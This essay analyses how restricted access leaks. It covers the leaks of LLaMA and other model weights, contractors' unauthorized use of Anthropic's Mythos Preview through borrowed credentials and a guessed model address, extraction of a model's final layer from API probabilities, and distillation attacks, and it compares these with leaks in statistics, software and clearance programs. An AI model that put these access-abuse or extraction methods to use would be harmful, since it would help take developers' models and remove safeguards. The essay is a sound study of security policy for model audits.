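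More recent incidents that resemble these cases did not involve weights given to outsiders. Mistral denied a new breach in September 2026, and *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) reported that the material on sale looked like code from a leak in May. Anthropic investigated a report of unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview (Fortune, 2026), but the companies in that program used the model without holding its weights. One possible reason for the lack of new cases is that developers now tend either to publish weights or to keep them on their own servers, so fewer outsiders hold weights they are supposed to keep secret. Leaks may also have happened and stayed hidden.

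### Programs with no known leak

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the largest version, which has 1.5 billion weights, because it feared misuse. Under a legal agreement, it shared that version with four research organizations: Cornell University, the University of Oregon, the University of Texas at Austin and a centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute. Of all the recipients discussed here, these were the most like auditors, because they studied topics such as bias, detection of machine-written text and use by extremists. OpenAI published the model in November 2019, and no earlier leak is known. That August, two researchers had gone to the expense of training and publishing their own imitation, which they would hardly have done if the original had been circulating.

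The four organizations have a clean record, but each held the model for less than nine months, which adds up to less than three organization-years. By the same test that gives the rule of three, that record is compatible with a leak rate as high as 63% per organization per year.

In May 2022, Meta offered OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, through a program much like LLaMA's. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply for a copy for non-commercial use. Guzman quotes the news site Vice as calling LLaMA the first proprietary AI model from a major tech firm to leak to the public. If Vice was right, OPT-175B had gone ten months without a public leak when LLaMA leaked.

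AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind, predicts the structure of proteins and how they bind to other molecules. Academic researchers have been able to request its weights for non-commercial use since November 2024. It has no well-known leak, but that is the weakest evidence of the three, because a biologist who passed the weights to a colleague at a drug company probably wouldn't make news the way a chatbot on 4chan does.

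The table compares the programs in order of date. Where no file size is available, the size assumes two bytes per weight.

| Model | Who could get the file | Approximate size | Public release expected? | Known leak | Leaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version (2019) | Four research organizations, under a legal agreement | 3 GB | Possibly | None | – |
| OPT-175B (2022) | Researchers whom Meta approved | 350 GB | No | None in the first ten months | – |
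| Stable Diffusion (2022) | Researchers who applied | Under 10 GB | Yes, soon | About five days before release | Unknown |
| LLaMA (2023) | Researchers, officials and civil society, case by case | Up to 130 GB per model | No | One week after the announcement | Known only as "llamanon"; Meta may have traced the link |
| SDXL 0.9 (2023) | Applicants with an academic email address; some testers and creators | 13 GB | Yes, in mid-July | Within four weeks | Unknown |
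| Mistral's 70-billion-weight model (2024) | A few selected customers | 140 GB before compression | No | Within four months | A customer's employee, whom Mistral did not name |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Unknown | 764 GB | Yes, the next day | One day before release | Unknown |
| AlphaFold 3 (2024) | Academic researchers who applied | A few GB at most | No | None | – |

### Which explanations fit?

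Meta's two programs come closest to an experiment on vetting. The company said it had shared LLaMA in the same way as its earlier language models. Yet LLaMA leaked within a week, while OPT-175B, one of those earlier models, apparently went at least ten months without leaking. Weak vetting may have made it possible for either model to leak, but it can't explain why only LLaMA did.

Far more people could run LLaMA than OPT-175B. OPT-175B needs several expensive data-centre chips. The largest LLaMA model could run on one, which cost about $2 an hour to rent, according to shawwn, and the smallest could run on a good home computer. CyberScoop reported that LLaMA matched or beat much larger models, including GPT-3. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, between the two releases, and by the time LLaMA came out many people wanted a chatbot of their own. But a popular model presumably also attracts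 more applicants, so Meta may have approved more people for LLaMA than for OPT-175B. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of public demand from that of the number of recipients.

Other cases suggest that the number of recipients alone does not explain which models leak. Mistral's model leaked after going to a few customers, while GPT-2 went to four organizations and, as far as anyone knows, did not leak. More recipients should still mean more risk, other things being equal, but the developers have published too few recipient counts to measure the effect here.

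Public demand is the explanation that best fits the cases. Stable Diffusion had more than 10,000 testers making 1.7 million images a day through a hosted service before the public could download it, and it ran on an ordinary graphics card. AlphaFold 3 appeals to a much smaller group, most of whom can get it legitimately. GPT-2 is a partial exception, since it was famous in 2019, though few people at the time had a use for it at home. Because a leak makes a model famous, its fame can be mistaken for the cause of the leak. Stable Diffusion's figures avoid this problem because they predate the leak. The evidence for LLaMA is mixed. Presser recalled that many early users thought its output was terrible until he found that the default settings were to blame, so people wanted the model before they knew how good it was.

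File size did little to prevent leaks. The smallest models in the table, GPT-2 and AlphaFold 3, have no known leak, while the largest, Llama 3.1 405B, reportedly leaked. RAND's point that large files make theft easier to notice applies to someone stealing weights from a developer's network, but a recipient with copy access has already downloaded the file with permission and can upload it from a computer the developer doesn't monitor. Large models need more hardware to run, so size may reduce leaks indirectly by reducing the number of people who want a copy.

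Three of the five leaks came shortly before a planned public release, when enthusiasts are watching for the file and a recipient may feel that sharing it a few days early does little harm. The harm in these cases was indeed limited, because everyone was about to get the model anyway. The developer of a closed frontier model never intends to publish its weights, so better guides are the leaks of LLaMA and Mistral's model, neither of which had a scheduled public release.

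None of these programs can show whether technical controls work, because all of them, including those that didn't leak, gave recipients a file they could copy.

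## Does access leak when the developer keeps the weights?

When the weights stay on the developer's servers, recipients have no file to upload, but people outside the program can still gain access to the model. In April 2026, a small group used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview without permission, starting on the day the company announced it.

### How outsiders reached Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 along with Project Glasswing, a program that let selected organizations use it to find and fix flaws in important software. The company held it back from everyone else because it was so good at attacking computers. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), the model had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic engineers with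 no security training could ask it in the evening for a way into a system and have working attack code by morning. Eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and around 40 other organizations got access.

Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private Discord channel had been using Mythos regularly since launch day. The channel was for people who look for news of unreleased AI models. The users proved their access to Bloomberg with screenshots and a live demonstration.

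To use a hosted model, a person needs a working login and the model's web address. The group used the credentials of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. They guessed the address from the way Anthropic had named its earlier models. As Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explained in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, they had learned these naming conventions from data that hackers took from Mercor, an AI training startup. The contractor's login presumably should not have worked for Mythos Preview. If it did, a person with such a login needed only the address to use the model.

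Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a "third-party vendor environment", meaning systems that its contractors use. It had no evidence that the access went any further or affected its core systems. The group said it acted out of curiosity and reportedly used the model only for harmless tasks.

More detail came out in August, when Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes how a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. They worked for data-labelling firms, which supply people to write and grade training examples. Access was possible for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview with the filters against biological weapons switched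 off. Anthropic learned of the incident from an outside tip in April, contained it within 90 minutes and closed off the access that day. Nobody took weights or customer data.

This is probably the incident that Bloomberg uncovered, since the month, the two weeks and the contractors all match. But the accounts differ on the method, and the published summaries of Anthropic's report don't connect the two. The contractors may have used the flaw to get a key and then guessed the address.

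### Did 40 companies mean thousands of people?

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen". By his count, Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies, but thousands of people inside them probably had access, and each additional company made a leak more likely.

The arithmetic supports him over a long period. If 3,000 people each have a 0.1% chance of leaking in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 95%. But the chance on any single day is below 1%, so the number of people with access is, by itself, a poor explanation for a leak on the first day. The first-day chance would be somewhat higher because curiosity about a new model peaks at launch.

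A better explanation is that the contractors' way in already existed. If the two accounts describe one incident, they had found it before Anthropic made Mythos Preview accessible. They worked for Anthropic's suppliers, and nothing published suggests that any Glasswing partner was involved. The same people would still have got in if Anthropic had chosen five partners instead of about 50.

Lindner was right that a list of organizations is a poor guide to how many people can reach a model, but he counted the wrong people. The Next Web reported that roughly 50,000 people used Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, and it is unknown how many of them could have reached Mythos Preview. An auditor program has the same problem if its model runs on systems that suppliers also use, because its risk depends partly on people who are not on the list of auditors.

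Lindner also concluded that if a Discord group could get in, China already had. China's intelligence services surely have the skill, but he offered no evidence that they got in. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026, and only one of its published cases involved a Mythos-class or Fable-class model (Fable is the version Anthropic offers to the public). That is mildly reassuring at best, because a careful spy with a valid login is hard to distinguish from a customer.

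### The Sora protest

Approved users can also share their access on purpose. In November 2024, OpenAI was letting hundreds of artists try Sora, its unreleased video generator. On 26 November, some of them put up a page on Hugging Face that used their own access to pass visitors' requests to OpenAI. Anyone could then make videos with Sora, although visitors never had the model itself.

The artists complained in an open letter that OpenAI, a company valued at $150 billion, was using them as unpaid testers and for publicity, and that they needed its approval before sharing anything they made. OpenAI replied that taking part was voluntary and nobody had to give feedback. The group said OpenAI suspended early access for all the artists after about three hours. OpenAI released Sora to the public less than two weeks later.

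Stricter identity checks would not have helped here, since OpenAI had invited the artists and knew who they were. The protest ended quickly because the artists wanted attention. A tester who quietly lent a login to a friend could have continued for much longer. Paid auditors have less reason to feel exploited, but an auditor who believes a developer is hiding a danger might also want the public to see it.

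### What the developer can take back

In both cases the developer could stop the leak, though it would first have to discover it. Meta could not stop the LLaMA leak once the weights were on file-sharing networks. The table also includes a case from Anthropic's misuse report, in which criminals stole a company's AI keys from its software vendors and used one of the keys to attack other organizations.

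| Leak of use | How outsiders got in | Duration | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora, November 2024 | Testers opened a public page | About three hours | The testers announced it |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Contractors' access | About two weeks | An outside tip |
| Stolen customer key, 2025–2026 | Theft from software vendors | About three weeks | Not public |

Anthropic took two weeks to learn that the Mythos Preview users existed and 90 minutes to shut them out, so faster detection would have helped far more than a faster response. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary from rud.is, notes that Anthropic has caught some misuse of compromised accounts only by looking across many requests over time. The company is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers who had arranged for it to keep none.

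Records also help a developer check for misuse after a safeguard fails. For eleven months, a faulty setting switched off the biological weapons filters on the human feedback platforms and stopped the system from logging what they would have flagged. Anthropic still had the conversations, so it had another model search them, and that model marked 1,197 as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from people testing the safeguards, and staff who read the remaining 62 found no clearly concerning misuse.

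Hosting also lets a developer treat users differently. The later Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, according to rud.is, but Fable 5 has broader filters and Mythos 5 is available only by invitation.

A far larger cut-off came on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models. Anthropic announced the same day that it had to disable them for all customers (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Some early testers, including Cisco and the security firm Dragos, kept access to the older Mythos Preview, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, but the European Union's cybersecurity agency was cut off. Two weeks later, Anthropic got permission to restore access for selected organizations, according to Moon (2026) in *Anthropic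 gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*.

The episode also shows a drawback of hosting for auditors, who depend on the company they are examining, and on its government, to keep the model available. An auditor partway through testing Mythos 5 that evening would have lost access to the model for reasons unrelated to the audit.

### What answers reveal about the weights

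A user without access to a model's weights can still recover some of them. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, through the ordinary paid service for under $20.

Just before a language model picks a word, it has a list of *h* numbers that summarize the text so far. The final layer, a table of weights W, turns these into a score for every word in the vocabulary:

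scores = W × summary

The vocabulary may have 100,000 entries, but *h* is typically a few thousand, and every set of scores is a mixture of the same *h* basic patterns, whatever the prompt. An attacker who collects more than *h* sets can use standard algebra to count the patterns, which reveals *h*, the width of the model. The attacker can also recover W from the patterns, except for an unknown *h* × *h* table that mixes its columns.

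OpenAI's service showed probabilities for only the few most likely words, but it also let customers raise the probability of specific words. Carlini and colleagues used this to push one word after another into the visible group and calculate its original score. They also found the width of the much larger GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that extracting its final layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their services after the researchers warned them.

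The last layer is a small part of a large model, about 0.4% of the weights in GPT-3, whose dimensions OpenAI has published. The researchers saw no practical way to extract the earlier layers, where the calculations are not simple multiplication. Nobody can run a model from its last layer alone, so this leak is minor compared with a stolen weights file. It still matters for audits, because grey-box access gives auditors the same kind of probabilities that OpenAI restricted. The developer can limit how many probabilities an auditor collects, or watch for someone who requests them word by word.

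### Copying a model by training on its answers

Distillation, which means training another model on a model's answers, is the greater danger in 2026. The copy has different weights but gains some of the original's abilities. Stanford trained Alpaca, its version of LLaMA, on about 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. Collecting them cost less than $500. Developers distill their own models to make cheaper versions, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* explains, but competitors can also distill them to save time and money, and their copies may lack the original's safeguards.

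In its August report, Anthropic counted a distillation attack as successful if the attacker got roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and they clearly improved another model at risky tasks such as hacking. Collecting that many in two weeks takes about one transcript every two minutes, which a simple program could manage, so the Mythos Preview group had enough time. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) considered distillation by far the most worrying possible use of the contractors' access. There is no public evidence that it happened.

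*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that small models trained to imitate ChatGPT picked up its style but gained little ability on tasks outside their training examples. Today's models write out long chains of reasoning and carry out tasks in many steps, so each transcript contains much more to learn from. Anthropic tested this by training models on real transcripts. It then tried to defend against copying by replacing the reasoning with summaries and paraphrasing what the model writes between steps. According to rud.is, these defences clearly reduced what the copies gained in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed, and Anthropic called the defences "not yet highly robust" against people trying to get around them.

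The defences also conflict with auditing. An auditor who wants to know whether a model is planning to deceive its users needs to read the original reasoning, which is also what a copier wants most. The scheme of Charnock and colleagues includes this reasoning even in black-box access. A developer that gives auditors full reasoning therefore has more need to limit the volume and keep the logs.

Distillation now happens on a large scale, according to Anthropic. ThePrint reported in September 2026 that the company said it had disrupted attacks from seven labs based in China, including DeepSeek and Moonshot. Anthropic linked the largest to Alibaba, accusing it of using Claude's answers to improve its Qwen models. Anthropic competes with these companies, and it can only count the attacks it noticed.

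### How much does hosting help?

Most leaks are much less severe when the developer hosts the model, because it can end them once it notices. But cutting off access doesn't undo what someone has already done with it. Attack code that the model wrote keeps working until somebody fixes the flaw it exploits, and anyone who trained a distilled copy still has it.

It is harder to judge whether hosting makes leaks less frequent, because nobody has counted the hosted programs that ran without a leak. Hosting could make leaks more frequent, since a login is easier to share than a terabyte of weights, and developers who feel safe because they keep the weights may let in more people. But a hosted account is a risk only until the developer closes it, which can happen as soon as the audit ends, whereas an auditor who downloads the weights remains a risk until every copy is deleted.

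Hosted access may be the safer choice even if it leaks more often. If a typical hosted leak does a tenth of the harm of a leaked weights file, hosting reduces expected harm as long as it makes leaks less than ten times as frequent. The Mythos Preview group apparently did far less than a tenth of that harm. A spy with the same two weeks of access could have collected attack code for dozens of systems, which would have made the advantage of hosting much smaller.

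## Does giving fewer people early access reduce leaks?

None of the AI programs that leaked had changed its number of recipients while keeping everything else the same. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) came close to doing this. Until July 2017, it showed its figures to ministers and officials a day before publication. It then ended that early access but kept publishing the same monthly statistics, and traders could still profit from knowing them early. If officials had been leaking, the pound should have moved before publication while they had early access, but not after they lost it.

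### Who saw British statistics early

Ministers wanted the figures in advance so they could comment on them promptly. The lists of approved people grew over time. Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe (2022), in *Drift Begone! Release Policies and Preannouncement Informed Trading*, learned through a freedom of information request that 10 or 11 people saw gross domestic product (GDP) figures early from 2006 to 2009, and about 50 did by 2015. In early 2017, 41 people saw retail sales figures before release, according to a Reuters analysis in Business Recorder. The number for labour market figures was 114, according to The Conversation's *In a victory against spin, ministers lose pre-release access to statistics*.

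The figures also reached people who weren't on the lists. Full Fact's *421 officials wrongly given early access to trade figures* reports that in one month trade statistics went to 421 unapproved officials, about eight times the 53 who normally saw them. *DWP permanent secretary Robert Devereux urged to launch review* (May, 2016) reports that in January 2016 someone without approval shared the gist of the employment figures with up to 300 people on a social media network. Schools Week reported a smaller breach at the education department, where seven unapproved officials received a minister's draft newspaper article containing unpublished test results. The approved lists therefore understated how many people had the numbers, though none of these cases shows that a trader got them.

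From 1 March 2017, John Pullinger, the head of the ONS, reduced both the number of people with early access and the hours of access they had. By June he had decided that this wasn't working, and he announced in *Ending Pre-Release Access to Official Statistics Produced by ONS* (Pullinger, 2017) that early access would end on 1 July. His stated concern was public trust, and the ONS denied that it was responding to reports of leaks, so his decision is poor evidence on whether the earlier cut had reduced leaks.

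### What happened to the pound

The first suspicions were based on little data. Reuters found that the pound had moved in the right direction just before the retail sales figures in eight months out of 12, but chance alone would produce at least that many about 19% of the time. Alexander Kurov, a finance professor at West Virginia University, analyzed 207 releases for the Wall Street Journal and found that government bond futures had moved in the right direction before 59.5% of them. Chance alone would produce a result that far from 50% less than 1% of the time.

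Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe then studied the pound's price against the dollar from 2012 to 2019. Markets react only to news they did not expect, so for each release the researchers calculated a surprise:

surprise = (published figure − median forecast) / standard deviation

Here the standard deviation is the typical forecasting error for that statistic, which makes different statistics comparable. The researchers then measured drift, which is how far the pound moved in the direction of the surprise during the 90 minutes before publication. Six announcements moved the pound noticeably, and two of them came from a private company that gave no officials early access. The table shows the results up to June 2017, in hundredths of a percent for a surprise of typical size.

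| Announcement | Officials saw it a day early? | Total price move | Share of the move before publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail sales | Yes | 22.4 | 46% |
| Consumer prices | Yes | 14.6 | 50% |
| Industrial production | Yes | 11.5 | 30% |
| GDP | Yes | 6.2 | None detected |
| Survey of manufacturers | No | 11.1 | None detected |
| Survey of builders | No | 4.0 | None detected |

After the ONS ended early access, the drift in its four announcements fell by 94%. The estimate is based on only 30 months of data, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 68% to one of 100%. The pound's reaction at publication grew by 32%, as expected if the news was now reaching the market all at once.

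The main rival explanation, that some traders were good at forecasting or had bought private data such as satellite images, does not obviously explain why their advantage would have ended in July 2017. Kurov and colleagues also found that the Brexit referendum of June 2016 had not changed the pattern. The two private surveys are a weaker check than they seem, because they showed no drift to begin with. They are more useful for comparing the reaction at publication, which fell by 47% for the surveys but rose for the ONS figures.

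Early access for officials probably contributed to the drift, although nobody has identified a leaker. Journalists are less likely to have leaked the figures. About a dozen of them saw the figures 40 minutes early in a locked room without phones or internet, and the researchers say these sessions continued under the new policy.

Some people doubted at first that the change had worked. On 18 July 2017, less than three weeks after it took effect, the pound fell by over half a cent in the minutes before weak inflation figures were published. A representative of currency dealers told Reuters (2017) that the new measures might not have been enough, while an analyst said that the pound had just reached a ten-month high and was due to slip. One month is too little evidence to tell which explanation is right.

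An earlier comparison with Sweden, where ministers get no such preview, supports the same conclusion. From January 2011 to March 2017, an average of 47% of the pound's reaction to British figures came in the hour before publication, compared with less than 2% of the krona's reaction to Swedish ones, according to tables published by WVU Today, the university's news service. The two countries differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the change within Britain.

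### Why did GDP not leak?

The list of officials who saw GDP figures early grew fivefold and was longer than the one for retail sales, yet GDP showed no drift. This is likely because GDP figures moved the pound about a quarter as much as retail sales did, so a tip about them was worth less. The survey of manufacturers moved the pound almost as much as industrial production did, but no officials saw it early and it had no drift either. Six announcements are too few to prove it, but the pattern suggests that a leak needs both someone with early access and someone willing to pay for the information. Public demand was also the best explanation for why LLaMA leaked and some other models did not.

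*Price Drift before U.S. Macroeconomic News* (Kurov, Sancetta and colleagues, 2017) studied stock and bond futures from 2008 to early 2014. For nine of the 20 announcements that moved these markets, prices began to drift about half an hour before publication, and this drift made up about 40% of the total move. The researchers estimated the profits from trading on it at roughly $184 million over six years. They also phoned and emailed the organizations that publish the figures to ask how they release them.

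| Release method | Announcements that moved markets | Of these, with drift |
|---|---|---|
| Posted online for everyone at once | 4 | 2 |
| Shown to journalists in a locked room first | 13 | 5 |
| Sent to journalists who had promised not to share them | 3 | 2 |

The counts alone are too small to show much. In a statistical model that also separated federal figures from others, stock futures drifted about twice as strongly when the only safeguard was a promise. The researchers could not find out how many people had access, so this result is about the safeguards, not the number of people. Removing outside recipients still leaves staff who could leak. Stock futures drifted for two of the four announcements that no outsiders saw early, which could mean that staff leaked them or that traders predicted them.

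Britain may yet widen early access again. In December 2025 the ONS promised a review by the end of 2026 that would consider bringing back briefings before publication, to help reporters get the numbers right (Benford, *James Benford to Ed Humpherson*). If the briefings return without the drift, controls would look more important than the number of recipients.

### One partner's copy of Windows

Companies sometimes share secrets with other companies for years. In February 2004, part of the source code of Windows 2000 and Windows NT 4 appeared on file-sharing networks. Microsoft kept this code, the human-readable form of the programs, secret but licensed it to selected partners, universities and governments. A crash file in the leaked archive pointed to a computer at Mainsoft, which had licensed the code since 1994 to help Windows programs run on other systems. Mainsoft acknowledged its licence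 and promised to cooperate with the investigation. Microsoft said the leak did not come from a break-in at its own network or from its programs for sharing code with customers and governments.

Nobody has publicly explained how the code left Mainsoft. A dishonest employee may have leaked it, or an outsider may have stolen it. The files dated from July 2000, so a copy had existed for three and a half years before it surfaced. Licensing the code to far fewer companies would not have prevented this leak unless Microsoft had cut Mainsoft. Requiring partners to delete old code might have helped, if the code leaked late in that period.

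### Early warnings about Microsoft's flaws

Since 2008, Microsoft has used the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) to tell security companies about flaws in its software before the monthly fixes come out. Members use the warning to prepare defences for their customers. Microsoft sometimes includes proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates a flaw by exploiting it and would be as useful to an attacker as to a defender.

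Microsoft fixed a serious flaw in Windows' remote-access software on 13 March 2012. Two days later, code that could crash unpatched computers was circulating publicly. Writing for Microsoft, Wee (2012) acknowledged in *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020* that the code appeared to match what members of its early-access program had received under a strict confidentiality agreement. According to SecurityWeek, the code also contained markers that Microsoft's security team used. In May, Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, for breaking the agreement. In *MAPP Update*, Wee (2012) said that Microsoft had strengthened its controls, but did not say how the firm had leaked the material or to whom.

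Microsoft has not expelled a second member, but it has since suspected further leaks. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Microsoft was investigating whether a member had leaked code used in attacks on Microsoft Exchange email servers. In July 2025 hackers broke into many organizations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, and Microsoft again looked into a possible leak, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025).

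The public evidence for the SharePoint leak is mostly about timing. Dustin Childs, who works for a program that buys reports of software flaws, told Reuters that members of Microsoft's early-access program had received warnings on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Microsoft saw the first attacks on 7 July, a day before it released its fixes. Childs thought a leak from Microsoft's program was the most likely explanation. But a researcher had demonstrated the original flaws at a hacking contest in May, so attackers may have learned of them another way. Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here* dates the first attacks as early as 24 June. If that is right, any leak from the program must have happened within hours of the first warning.

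These cases allow a rough estimate of the leak rate. The Wall Street Journal put MAPP's membership at about 80 companies in 2021. If it was always around that size, the program's 18 years amount to about 1,440 company-years. One confirmed leak gives a rate of 0.07% per company per year, and counting the two suspected leaks as well would triple it. Across all 80 companies, that adds up to a 6% to 17% chance of a leak each year. Any leaks to spies who kept them secret would raise these figures by an unknown amount.

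Microsoft responded in 2025 by limiting what it shares with some members and when. Its spokesman said the limits covered "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments", which include China. Microsoft now gives members in those countries only general information, six hours before the fixes come out, and no proof-of-concept code. About a dozen Chinese companies were members, according to Windows Central.

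If every member were equally likely to leak, restricting 12 of the 80 would cut the risk by about 15%. Microsoft evidently thought these members were more likely to leak than others, because the law could oblige even an honest company to pass the information on. A list of organizations doesn't include the people who receive information this way, just as it doesn't include the contractors who reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The shorter notice also limits the damage, since an attacker with a six-hour lead has little time to use it. The drawback is that honest Chinese security firms have only six hours to protect their customers.

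### Short embargoes among Linux distributors

Organizations that distribute the Linux operating system also privately warn each other about security flaws. Their old mailing list, vendor-sec, closed in 2011 after an intruder broke into the computer that hosted it and probably read the messages. Every member's messages went through that computer, so vetting members more strictly or admitting fewer of them would not have stopped the intruder.

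The main successor, linux-distros, publishes its rules. A flaw may stay secret for at most 14 days, and preferably for less than seven. The server encrypts each message separately for each subscriber. Members may use the information only to fix the flaw, and may share it only with colleagues who need it for that purpose. Once the details become public, the embargo ends and somebody must post the flaw to an open list.

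The short limit gives members fewer days in which to leak, and a leak can shorten the secrecy by two weeks at most. It also discourages distributors from delaying a fix, but a complicated repair may take longer than two weeks. When researchers discovered Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in most modern processors, chip makers and software companies kept them secret for about seven months in order to prepare. The news still came out six days before the planned date in January 2018, partly because outsiders had noticed unusual changes to Linux and guessed the reason. The longer preparation involved more publicly visible work, which let outsiders work out the secret without anyone breaking a promise.

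The linux-distros list publishes statistics on the flaws it handles and how long each embargo lasts, but not on how often members leak. So the statistics can't show whether a 14-day embargo is safer than a 30-day one. But they show that a program can publish its record without revealing anyone's secrets, and a developer could publish a similar record of its auditors' access.

### People, organizations or days?

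A developer could set separate limits on how many people get access, how many organizations they come from, and how many days access lasts. For example, it might let one audit firm assign 60 employees, or let six firms send two people each.

The number of organizations is the easiest measure to count and probably the least informative. Mainsoft and Hangzhou DPTech each belonged to a program with many members, and the owner could not have known in advance which member to remove. Fewer organizations should still mean fewer computer networks to break into and fewer governments with legal power over a recipient. But none of these cases provides a before-and-after comparison of a program that cut its membership and changed nothing else.

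The evidence on whether shorter access reduces leaks is mostly reasoning, and how far it holds depends on the secret. The 41 people on the retail sales list had each new figure for one day a month, or about 1.3 recipient-years a year in total. If one of them leaked one figure a year, the leak rate would be about 75% per recipient-year, which is absurd for civil servants. The usual formula fails here because the risk came with each new figure rather than each day of access. An official who sees a figure three hours early instead of 24 can still phone a trader. The length of access matters more for something that stays valuable and in the same place, like Mainsoft's copy of Windows or a login to a hosted model, because a thief can steal it at any time.

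The evidence is strongest for the number of people, and it comes from the ONS. But ending early access also cut the number of organizations and days to almost nothing, and the study can't separate the effects of the three. It can't isolate the effect of the partial cut in March 2017 either, because it counts those four months as part of the period before the change. So there is good evidence that taking access away from dozens of people reduces leaks, but no measurement of what a developer would gain by admitting five auditors instead of ten. A developer also can't cut access as far as the ONS did, because an audit needs at least some auditors, while the ONS could publish its figures without showing them to ministers first.

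## Does vetting people reduce leaks?

An owner that has to share access can try to pick people who won't leak. The US government does this on a huge scale. It investigates people before they see classified information and keeps checking them afterwards. It also publishes how many people hold clearances, so we can estimate how often they turn out to be spies. Vetting probably prevents some leaks, but nobody knows how many, and the people behind four of the best-known American leaks since 2010 had all passed it.

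### What a clearance involves

Someone who needs a security clearance fills in a long questionnaire about their life. Investigators check the answers against official records and, for Top Secret, the level above Confidential and Secret, also conduct interviews. An official then weighs the results against 13 guidelines. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) lists them, and they cover matters such as debts, drugs, crime, foreign influence and past security violations. A clearance makes someone eligible to see classified information, but they should still see only what their job requires. In spring 2026, investigations took an average of 57 days for the group of jobs that includes Secret clearances and 82 days for the group that includes Top Secret, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly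 Progress Report* (2026).

Until recently, the government reinvestigated people with Top Secret clearances every five years and those with Secret clearances every ten, according to the news page of Joint Base San Antonio. If someone ran into trouble at a random point in a five-year cycle, the next check was two and a half years away on average. Continuous vetting replaces these scheduled checks with automated searches of records, information from the person's agency, and an investigation when something turns up. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which investigates people for most of the government, stopped offering the old reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. That April, it had begun enrolling contractors' staff in Rap Back, an FBI service that reports new arrests of people whose fingerprints are on file.

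More frequent checks also produce more work. The backlog of alerts for investigators to resolve tripled in one quarter, from 9,000 to 27,000, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). The council rated the government's progress on managing risk "Poor" because improvements to continuous vetting were late. The automated searches find only what leaves a record, such as an arrest or an unpaid loan, so they usually miss a grudge against a manager.

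### How often do clearance holders spy?

Katherine Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017) studies 209 Americans who spied, tried to spy or committed related offences, including leaks to the press. It uses the best public list of such offenders, which comes from PERSEREC, a Pentagon research centre. Of the 67 who began in 1990 or later, 37 held a clearance when they started, 29 did not, and the status of one is unknown.

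Counts of clearance holders are patchy for those years. The Defense Department alone had 4.3 million in 1985 and 2.1 million in 2000, according to Herbig and Wiskoff. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) reported that the total for the whole government fell from 5.1 million in 2013 to just over 4 million in 2016. An average of 3.5 million from 1990 to 2015 is a reasonable guess. Over 26 years, that makes 91 million holder-years, and

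37 offenders / 91 million holder-years = 0.41 per million holders per year

The table shows how much the answer depends on the guess, and on how many offenders the authorities catch.

| Average number of holders | Holder-years | Detected offenders per million holders per year | True rate if one offender in ten is detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 65 million | 0.57 | 5.7 |
| 3.5 million | 91 million | 0.41 | 4.1 |
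| 5 million | 130 million | 0.28 | 2.8 |

With 37 cases, chance alone makes the rate uncertain by about a third in either direction. What counts as a case and who counts as a clearance holder matter more. In October 2019, 4.24 million people were eligible for access to classified information, but only 2.95 million had it, according to the *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) from ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence. If the proportion was similar in earlier years, counting only people with access would raise the rate by about 44%.

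The list of offenders also leaves out careless leaks and spies whom nobody has caught or publicly named. Ana Montes, an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, reported to Cuba for 17 years before her arrest, so some people who began spying around 2010 may still be spying. Not every case on the list was a leak, because the authorities stopped 19 of the 67 later offenders before they passed anything on.

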